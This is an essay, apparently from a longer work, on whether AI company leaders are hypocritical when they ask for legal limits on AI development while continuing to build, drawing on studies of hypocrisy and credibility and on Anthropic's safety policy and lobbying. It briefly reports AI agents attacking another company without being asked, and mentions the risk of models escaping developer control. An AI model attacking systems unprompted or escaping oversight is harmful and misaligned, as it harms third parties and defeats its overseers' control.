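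Anthropic gave notice and reasons. The Risk Reports are a real attempt at repair, although the company writes them itself and decides what to leave out. But Anthropic has been less willing to acknowledge what it withdrew. In its announcement, it never mentions the pledge to pause, and it describes the policy as a "living document" that it had always planned to change.

### The version now in force

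The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a page updated on 2 December. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic means models that could take over the work of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has such a model or will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case, it will match their safety, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

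None of these requires a delay if Anthropic is level with several competitors and one of them is careless, which is the situation it gives as its reason for the change. A single careless company near the frontier is enough to suspend the commitment to match the others. Competitors can't bring that commitment into force by signing anything, because Anthropic judges the evidence. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Since Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in, the starting point will often determine what it does.

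Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold itself. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold like this without the required safeguards, whereas the current one calls for more work on security, monitoring and testing.

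At the end of the month, Anthropic paused anyway, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This seems to go beyond what the policy required, unless Anthropic believes it has a clear lead. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and it is too early to say whether this pause will qualify. Anthropic can end the pause at any time without breaking its word, so the pause gives less assurance about next year than a promise would.

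In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely (Amodei, 2026). He may well mean it, but the commitment binds Anthropic very little because it depends on a change in the company's own beliefs. He also describes a pledge that outsiders can check more easily. Anthropic committed to let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, and it has begun doing so.

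Even a nonbinding goal can be useful if it is specific. Anthropic aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but it had stated the criterion and deadline in advance.

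### Sixteen companies and the White House

Wang and colleagues assessed whether AI companies had kept the commitments they made to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on about 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

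The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent and Anthropic scored 80, while Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, scored 13.3. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Those 11 companies may have excellent security. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it has kept its security commitment and still scores zero. The researchers accept this. Their scores measure what companies have shown, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

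There is still a good reason to score silence this way. A public commitment is supposed to assure people, and it can't do that for long if they have no means of telling whether the company has kept it. If silence earned the benefit of the doubt, a company that had done nothing could get full marks by publishing nothing. Secrecy is easier to defend for security than for most other subjects, because details may help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably say more than they do. (Some of them hardly develop models of their own, and may have few weights to guard.)

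High scores also need careful reading. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9 percent. The other companies resemble Bartel's man who believes in giving money to every homeless person he meets but never meets any. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

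The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies may already have been doing many of these things. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic's current policy partly meets this recommendation by requiring an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe.

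## What failing to practise reveals, and how audiences respond

Most advocates never promise anything about their own conduct, so listeners have to judge them partly by what they do. If the lake owner campaigns for the cap but hasn't fitted filters, many people will conclude that she doesn't mean what she says. To know whether they are right, they would need to compare how likely she would be to fit filters if she were sincere and if she weren't.

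Suppose the town starts by giving her a 50 percent chance of being sincere. Filters are cheap, so 60 in 100 sincere owners would have fitted them by now, and 20 in 100 insincere owners would have done so for the publicity. That leaves 40 sincere owners and 80 insincere ones without filters. The chance that an owner without filters is sincere is therefore 40 in 120, or 33 percent.

Now suppose that filters are expensive, and that one owner's filters would do nothing for the fish because her customers would move to the factory across the bay. Of 100 sincere owners, only 10 would fit filters, and of 100 insincere owners, 5 would. That leaves 90 sincere and 95 insincere owners without filters. If she has none, the chance that she is sincere is 90 in 185, or just under 49 percent, so the town learns almost nothing about her sincerity.

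The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which here comes to:

odds that she is sincere, given no filters = odds beforehand × (share of sincere owners without filters ÷ share of insincere owners without filters)

The bracketed term is 0.5 when filters are cheap and about 0.95 when they are expensive and futile. People's prior opinion of her also matters. Townspeople who were 90 percent sure of her would still be 82 percent sure after learning that she hadn't bought cheap filters.

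Fitting the expensive filters is much better evidence, since 10 of every 15 owners who do so are sincere. Going first can therefore reassure people a good deal even where failing to go first should hardly worry them. The town could also judge an owner by a less expensive test. If 90 in 100 sincere owners would let the council's inspector in, but only 30 in 100 insincere ones would, then an owner who refuses has a 12.5 percent chance of being sincere, which makes refusal much stronger evidence against her than not fitting the filters.

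### Whether her claims are true

Bryan Caplan, in *You Don't Believe You!*, distinguishes two kinds of hypocrisy. Someone who eats meat while saying that everyone has a moral duty to be vegan is guilty of normative hypocrisy. He is probably just morally flawed, which tells us little about whether veganism is a duty. Someone who eats meat while saying that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier is guilty of positive hypocrisy, and probably doesn't believe what he says about the food.

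In the lake example, "all ten of us ought to have filters" is a moral claim, and the owner's lack of a filter is poor evidence against it. But if she also tells the council that filters pay for themselves within two years, the fact that she hasn't bought one gives the council reason to question that claim.

Caplan thinks normative hypocrisy lowers a person's credibility only slightly, because nearly everyone is guilty of some. He would barely discount a divorced Catholic's macroeconomic research, for example. He makes an exception for very scrupulous people. If someone who has kept demanding principles for years breaks one, she may never have believed in it. If 95 in 100 sincere owners this scrupulous would have bought the cheap filters, such an owner's failure to buy them cuts the chance that she is sincere to about 6 percent.

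His distinction is useful, but he takes it too far. One of his examples of positive hypocrisy is a severe alcoholic who says he would never do anything to hurt his family. The man may well believe it, just as smokers know that cigarettes are bad for them but smoke anyway. Failing to act on a claim is good evidence that the speaker doesn't believe it only when acting on it would be easy and would clearly benefit the speaker.

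Non-practice may also be evidence of how hard a standard is to meet. In *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice*, Carey (2024) imagines Betty, who tries to be a good environmentalist but sometimes takes a bath instead of a shower or skips the trip to the bottle bank. When she asks others what they do, her activist friend Fred says he always follows best practice, and her neighbours all say the same. The neighbours are lying. Betty concludes that the standard is easy to meet and that she is unusually weak-willed. Carey counts this as an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone in her capacity as a knower.

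This harm comes from falsely claiming to comply. If a secret polluter says that her filters run well, the owner of the dye works may think that he can afford them too. She wouldn't mislead him in this way if she admitted that she had no filters, which is another reason for openness.

Isserow and Klein suggest that a hypocrite's failure to meet her own standard may be a sign that the standard is too demanding, and Carey adds that it is a better sign if she was well motivated and had plenty of money. But if she hasn't installed filters, that can't be strong evidence both that she doesn't care and that filters cost too much. The better expense explains the missing filters, the less reason we have to infer that she doesn't care. Expense would be a poor explanation for the paper mill in the earlier example, which could pay for filters out of nine days' profit.

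Bloomfield (2018), in *The Character of the Hypocrite*, worries more about trust. Like Piovarchy, he separates hypocritical acts from hypocritical people. A habitual hypocrite says whatever is to her advantage, so what she says is true only by accident. If an expert witness attacks a rival's technique while using it himself, Bloomfield thinks a court should doubt all of the witness's testimony. He also thinks the habit spreads from one part of a hypocrite's life to others, because she has to tell more lies to protect the earlier ones.

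He says it doesn't matter whether the hypocrite is manipulative, weak-willed or deceiving herself. But it surely matters to her listeners. A weak-willed factory owner may be an excellent source on what her waste does to fish, even if she can't reliably predict how much her factory will discharge next month. Listeners can also work out which lies would help her. A polluter who says that her waste gives swimmers a rash would benefit from denying it, so listeners have more reason to believe her on that subject than to believe an owner whose factory is clean.

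There is little direct evidence on whether people who condemn what they do themselves care less about others. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), 61 people chose between earning more money and giving fewer electric shocks, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to a stranger. At least a week later, they rated how much blame somebody deserved for profiting from a stranger's shocks, without knowing that these were the same choices they had faced themselves. Participants who blamed others for choices they had also made tended to be less motivated to help other people. The sample is small, and the study is about blaming people in private, so it doesn't show that someone who campaigns for a rule and blames nobody is selfish.

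### What people call hypocrisy, and what they mind about it

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) suggest that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a misdeed implies that one doesn't commit it. In the first of five online studies testing this, 619 people read about situations such as a student cheating on a chemistry exam or a runner taking drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

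In the third study, people thought worse of someone who condemned illegal downloading and then did it than of someone who falsely denied doing it. In a replication with 338 people, both were again judged more harshly than wrongdoers who had said nothing, but the gap between hypocrites and liars was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

The fourth study matters most for campaigners. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Jillian Jordan, the lead researcher, calls this forgiveness "striking" in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the last study, characters confessed to a different but equally serious misdeed, and participants didn't forgive them. So people seem to reward an admission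 because it corrects a false impression, not because they admire confession in general.

An owner who opens her speeches by saying that her factory pollutes can take some comfort from this. But people judged honest hypocrites only to be no worse than other wrongdoers, and they may still have thought badly of them. These characters also didn't defend what they did. An owner who says she will keep polluting until the cap arrives, and explains why, might seem more honest than they did or more brazen.

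People use the word "hypocrite" more freely than most philosophers do. Bloomfield reports results from a 2013 study by Alicke, Gordon and Rose. In one story, a priest committed adultery once through weakness of will, and 83.2 percent of participants called him hypocritical. The figure rose to 91.8 percent when he did it repeatedly. In another, a student named Ronald partied far more than he studied and criticised others for slacking. Ninety percent called him hypocritical when he knew he was a poor student, and 74.3 percent still did when he sincerely believed he was working as hard as he could. Fifty-seven percent even called parents hypocritical who told their children not to take drugs and admitted having taken them when young.

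This last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the leniency that Jordan and colleagues found. People can call someone hypocritical without thinking badly of her, and many participants may only have meant that the parents' words didn't match their past. Bloomfield thinks the wording of the advice matters too. A parent who says that drugs did her no harm but grounds her child for using them applies a double standard, while one who says "don't make the mistake I made" applies the same standard to everybody.

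Daniel Effron and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (2018). They argued that people condemn a mismatch between words and deeds when they think someone is claiming a moral benefit she hasn't earned, such as admiration or a clear conscience. On this view, the owner does herself more harm by accepting the town's award for services to the lake than by asking for the cap. Other experiments Effron worked on suggest the reaction depends partly on culture. People condemned a misdeed more when the wrongdoer had preached against it, but the difference was smaller in Indonesia, India and Japan than in the United States.

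Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, asked 962 Americans in two studies to judge people who harmed the environment. Half read about someone who had preached green principles. For example, Sofia drives to work every day, and in one version she has just told her colleagues to switch to bicycles. The second study used invented news posts about politicians. Participants rated the acceptability of the conduct at 3.49 on average when the politician had preached nothing and 2.83 when he had preached against it. The difference was smaller among people who strongly supported climate policies.

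So a charge of hypocrisy may work best on people who already dislike the policy. This may be because, as *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (2023) argues, people mostly point out others' inconsistencies when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them, for example by making them look bad or telling them what to do. If that is right, an owner who finally buys filters probably won't win over her fiercest critics, because they can point to another inconsistency, such as the car she drives.

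### Trust in the speaker

Climate researchers often advise people to use less energy, and critics often point out how much the researchers fly. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber gave each participant one of 18 descriptions of a climate researcher who advises an audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. On a credibility scale from −1 to 1, the researcher averaged 0.55 if he used little energy at home and 0.00 if he used a lot. Participants minded high energy use at home more than flying, even though flying adds far more to a researcher's emissions, as Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* points out.

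*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) repeated the test with 3,646 Americans. This time the researcher also recommended one public policy. Afterwards, an audience member asked about the researcher's home. In one version he had a modest house and green electricity. In the other he had a large house and a high bill, and hadn't yet switched to a green supplier that cost slightly more. His credibility averaged 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second.

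This is a large difference, but part of it comes from the way credibility was measured. Participants rated six statements, one of which was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and the answer to that one was more or less given in the story. A shift of two points out of five on that statement alone would produce about 0.17 of the 0.44 gap. The other statements covered such things as his sincerity and the quality of his advice, and the gap seems too large to come only from the statement about consistency.

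The researcher can win this trust back. In a second study, with 1,772 people, participants who read that he used to waste energy but had reformed found him about as credible as a researcher with a small footprint. Partial reform worked too, although at home it meant only efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat. An insincere advocate can make those changes as easily as a sincere one, so by the earlier arithmetic they should hardly count as evidence of sincerity.

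Being perfect may not help an advocate. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who had read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist or a neighbour, who recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10 percent more. In one version she hadn't signed up for it, ate a lot of meat and had one of the least efficient homes in the country. In another she had signed up, had cut down on meat and avoided flying when she could. In a third she never flew, ate no meat or cheese and had one of the most efficient homes.

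The first Branner did worst, and her lapses damaged her much more when she was a scientist than when she was a neighbour. The third did marginally worse than the second. Sparkman and Attari suggest this is because people resent those who make them feel inadequate. The second and third Branners had both bought the plan they recommended. Listeners seem to want an advocate to do what she asks of them, and may not care much about the rest of her life.

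### Support for the policy

The researcher's home energy use affected support for his policies much less than it affected trust in him. Attari and colleagues tested six policies, including a carbon tax, more nuclear power and better public transport. For five of them, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he used a lot of energy at home, equivalent to one listener in five moving down one step, say from supporting the policy to being neutral. The sixth policy, investing in renewable energy, was already popular, and the difference of 0.07 could have been chance.

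Support for the tax varied much more with how credible participants found the researcher. Of the 34 who rated him least credible when he proposed a carbon tax, 26 opposed the tax. Of the 81 who rated him most credible, 69 supported it. But participants gave their views on the policy before they rated the researcher, and people who already opposed carbon taxes may have rated him lower for proposing one. Only the difference between the two randomly assigned versions shows the effect of his conduct, and that difference was 0.2 points.

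Even this may overstate the damage to someone who campaigns only for a law. The researcher had just told his audience to use less energy at home, so he was ignoring his own advice, and his only reason was that he hadn't got round to following it. He resembles the owner who hasn't bought cheap filters. The experiment didn't test advocates who asked only for a rule binding everyone, or who explained why acting alone would achieve little. Such an advocate might lose less support, especially if she gave her reason before anyone asked.

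### What the audience does next

In a model fitted to the same study's data, the share of people who intended to save energy at home rose from 32 percent among those who found the researcher least credible to 92 percent among those who found him most credible. Again, people who already meant to save energy may have found him more credible. People also don't always act on their intentions, and Attari and colleagues accept that they don't know how many did what they said, or how long the effect lasted.

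A field study gives better evidence. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, studied a campaign that ran from 2012 to 2015 in Connecticut towns with 1.4 million residents between them. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador" who encouraged households to buy solar panels at a group price. About two thirds of the ambassadors didn't buy panels through the scheme themselves. Those who did recruited 62.8 percent more residents, according to the version published in *Nature*. (A late draft gave the figure as 38 percent.)

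The ambassadors who bought panels may have been keener than those who didn't. To check this, the researchers used the fact that some ambassadors couldn't have bought panels however keen they were, because their roofs were unsuitable (too shaded, for instance). In the draft, they compared ambassadors by roof suitability and estimated that an ambassador's own panels led to about 27 more installations per town, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 45. The method assumes that an ambassador's roof affects the neighbours only through the panels on it. That might not hold in a town where every house is in the shade, but the researchers found much the same pattern when they accounted for how many homes were suitable.

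Follow-up experiments tested why the panels mattered. In the first, 200 people rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't, a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation. In the second, 399 people read a scenario in which they also overheard the ambassador saying what he really thought of solar power. The effect of his own panels fell to a quarter of a standard deviation. The average rating was 4.89 when the ambassador had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had panels but privately thought them useless.

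People seem to have used the ambassador's roof to work out whether he thought panels were a good buy, which is close to Caplan's positive hypocrisy. If they had mainly been punishing hypocrisy, the ambassador without panels should have done badly in both experiments. Solar panels usually save a household money after a few years, whatever the neighbours do, so an ambassador who doesn't want any gives people a reason to hesitate.

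The lake owner isn't asking anyone to buy filters alone, and she says that whoever bought them first would lose. Her not having filters is consistent with this, so it gives the others no reason to think she doubts what she says. But she has to explain her position clearly, because people who hear only that she wants cleaner factories may treat her like the ambassador. In a third experiment, with 1,206 people, the effect also appeared for wearing a mask when ill, replacing a lawn, buying carbon offsets and buying only second-hand goods, though it was less than half as large as in the first.

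Words can also change behaviour without any visible action to back them. In *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision*, Kessler (2017) gave people in workplace fundraising campaigns an easy way to announce support for a charity without committing to give. Donations rose by 865 dollars per campaign, or 16 percent. Presumably colleagues took the announcements as a sign that the charity was worth supporting, and had no reason to think the people making them weren't giving.

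Exposing a hypocrite doesn't necessarily make people less generous towards the cause. Niella and colleagues asked participants to divide 100 dollars among an environmental charity, one that denies climate change and one unconnected with the environment. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the choice of one randomly chosen person. Those who had read about hypocritical politicians were angrier than those who had read about harmful but not hypocritical ones, but gave the environmental charity about the same amount.

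### Whether this applies to companies

In nearly all these experiments, one person talks to people who might copy her. A company that campaigns for a rule usually addresses legislators, regulators and customers, who can't copy it and may be able to demand its records. Its rivals are more like the neighbours in Connecticut, since they would want to know whether the company thinks compliance is affordable.

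People call companies hypocritical for the same sort of mismatch. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz found that people thought a company more hypocritical if it declared its social responsibility before behaving badly than if it did so afterwards. This fits the idea that people resent a false signal, because the earlier statement had misled them for longer. A company that already has an open pipe should therefore mention the pipe when it launches its campaign.

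Companies may also get less forgiveness than individuals. *Calculating Hypocrites Effect* (2021) concerns individuals, and finds that people judge a contradiction between words and deeds more harshly when they think the person is highly competent. That may be partly why Branner's lapses hurt her more as a scientist. A large company has lawyers, accountants and a press office, so people will probably assume that it noticed the contradiction and accepted it.

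A company's conduct is a less clear sign of sincerity. An owner who runs her own factory both makes the speech and decides about the filters. The tannery's environment manager has no say over the filters, so the town can't judge her sincerity from the open pipe. The town can still learn something from it about what the directors are willing to pay for, which matters more to anyone who has to predict what the company will do. Such predictions may not hold for long, since a new board can change the company's priorities within a year.

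A company's conduct is better evidence about its factual claims than a private person's is. A company has engineers and accounts, so if it tells the council that filters are cheap but doesn't buy any, its failure is harder to put down to weakness of will. But where competition makes acting alone expensive, as in the second calculation above, the town would learn more from whether the company does things that cost it little and give its rivals no advantage, such as publishing what comes out of its pipe.

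## AI companies that call for limits they do not adopt alone

Several companies that build advanced AI have asked for limits on how fast anyone may build it, but have kept building it themselves. Critics often accuse them of ignoring their own advice. That depends on what they advised, and hardly any of them has said that a company should stop on its own.

### What each of them asked for

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Elon Musk signed in March 2023, is the nearest thing to a call to stop. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Musk had just incorporated xAI. Its first model, Grok, came out in November 2023, after the six months were over, and xAI itself ranked Grok below GPT-4, so the company probably didn't violate the proposed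 pause. Founding xAI is still hard to reconcile with the letter, which criticized an "out-of-control race" that Musk was about to join.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he compares studying alignment in 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he wants to slow down now because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. If those reasons are sincere, he opposed a pause then and supports slowing down now because the situation changed.

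Anthropic's CEO had already asked for binding rules in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory testing and audits, with the release of models that fell short "blocked or reversed". On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask their employers to stop.

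Amodei's September plan had three steps: each company would let independent evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

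On 30 November, three more statements appeared within hours of one another. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, let the government block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Their OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Hassabis asked for less, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

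Amodei wrote that he opposed stopping or pausing AI development on the same day that VandeHei and Allen's column ran under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" A week later, in a post reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he said that American companies shouldn't pause except as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", but thought it was worth trying.

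So most of these people are like the lake owner who asks for a cap on all ten factories without saying that any one factory should stop if the others don't.

### The critics

Critics disagree about what is wrong. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (16 September) reported the Vice-President's remark and added that nobody had named a forthcoming model that the new caution would delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wished sarcastically for someone who could do something about it. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the companies' staff, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies."

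These criticisms all suggest that people who believed the warnings would act differently. In August 2026 the consumer watchdog Public Citizen criticized the companies' politics, accusing them of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning about AI cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

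David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't.

Sacks's charge is hard to combine with the charge of lip service, because a company that wants rules in order to crush its competitors really does want them, while one offering lip service would be happy if they never passed. A company could want weak rules that hurt its rivals and resist strong ones that would hurt itself, but a critic who claims this has to show which rules it supported and which it fought.

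In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that nobody can really trust anything AI executives say, calling them "self-interested billionaires", but that the technology is dangerous and Congress should regulate it strictly. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead of the companies. Her argument separates the claim from the people making it, which most accusations of hypocrisy don't do. Because she distrusts the executives, she can't count their warnings as evidence of the danger and has to rely on what others have found.

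### What would happen if one company stopped

Anthropic has long answered calls for it to stop by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In a statement quoted in Lawfare, it calls this position "a calculated bet". The argument assumes that others would take Anthropic's place if it stopped, and whether that is true depends on how long it stopped for and how far ahead it was.

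Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six weeks. No rival catches up in that time, so the world's most advanced model arrives six weeks later than it would have, and rivals offset none of the delay. If the company is only one week ahead, its rival takes the lead after the first week. The pause then delays the most advanced model by one week instead of six, so the rival offsets five sixths of the delay. If the company stops for good, its rivals eventually build whatever it would have built, so it delays the most advanced model by no more than its lead.

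These figures depend on rivals carrying on at the same speed. Rivals may instead speed up to win the customers that the pausing company loses, or slow down if they had been copying its work or racing to keep up with it. Amodei writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a pause by the leader should remove some of that pressure.

This supports Anthropic's refusal to stop permanently better than it supports a refusal to pause for a few weeks. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, says that Anthropic is winning the race. If he is right, a short pause by Anthropic would be unusually effective, but it would also shrink its lead, so the company couldn't repeat it indefinitely.

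The same reasoning applies to countries. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's argument that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. This is compatible with refusing an American pause without China, since a country may accept losing part of its lead but not all of it. But it makes "China would overtake us" a poor answer to any proposal that would delay the United States by less than its lead.

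Amodei also believes that other companies will follow Anthropic's example, which would make displacement negative. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, though the mechanism is plausible. It works for practices that attract staff, such as publishing safety research. There is less reason to expect it to work for giving up the most powerful models, because working on those models also attracts staff.

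Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists but thinks it doesn't justify the harm Anthropic does by competing for the lead. That competition draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and he considers the standards that win the second race woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession in his essay that a company can set an example without being in front. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous the models will be. If good engineering makes the risks very small, as Amodei thinks it can, the effect may be worth drawing others into the race.

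Anthropic did adopt one limit alone, and it quickly lost business to a competitor. Early in 2026, it refused to let the American defence department use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk and announced a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI said that its own principles ruled out the same uses. If OpenAI holds to them, Anthropic lost the contract without the harmful uses moving to a competitor. Companies that argue restraint would achieve nothing tend to assume that whoever takes the business will also do the harm.

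### Why they ask for a law

The companies could try to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent them. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to delay new models resembles such a deal. Even a public offer to stop if rivals do could draw scrutiny from the authorities, who have sometimes treated such offers as invitations to collude.

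Amodei therefore has a reason to go to the government first. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November. This is true, and it explains why he doesn't rely on a voluntary agreement. He doesn't claim that his company should do nothing alone in the meantime, and this argument wouldn't show that it should. Since universal compliance requires a law, we should judge companies like his largely by what they do when somebody writes a bill.

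### What they did about particular bills

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly 3 million dollars on federal lobbying in 2025. The law requires companies to list the subjects and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took, so letters, donations and leaked drafts are better evidence of their positions.

Public Citizen's charge fits OpenAI's record fairly well. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI lobbied to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the high-risk category. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and outside audits of the most powerful models and let the state's attorney general sue. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2026, OpenAI published a policy plan that called for auditing regimes and incident reporting, both of which had been in SB 1047. The same year it supported an Illinois bill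 to limit AI companies' liability for catastrophic harm.

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because AI safety is a matter for the federal government. A company can sincerely hold that view, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive and would do little that one good set couldn't. But a company that considers European rules too strict and state rules too fragmented should be able to name a binding federal bill that it wants Congress to pass, and some have now been introduced.

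Brockman's case is more awkward. He co-signed the November memo asking for limits, but he and his wife have also given or pledged 50 million dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The group says it wants a single national framework, and the money is the Brockmans' own, not OpenAI's. Still, someone who wants limits on superintelligence could have put that money toward getting them.

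Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have applied to his company, xAI. Critics of the 2023 letter seldom mention this evidence in his favour.

Anthropic's record is more mixed than OpenAI's. It asked for amendments to SB 1047 and, after getting many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, which became law in 2025. The endorsement committed Anthropic to little that was new, because the law mostly required things the company said it already did. Amodei publicly opposed a federal proposal to block state regulation of AI without replacing it, and in 2026 the company gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour regulation.

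On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In June, Amodei had wanted a block on the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards. That is a broader test, because a model can fall well short of such standards without anyone being able to prove that a disaster is imminent.

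Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock pointed out that they would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the department strengthen the federal rules later. Hashim says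 it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and automated AI research.

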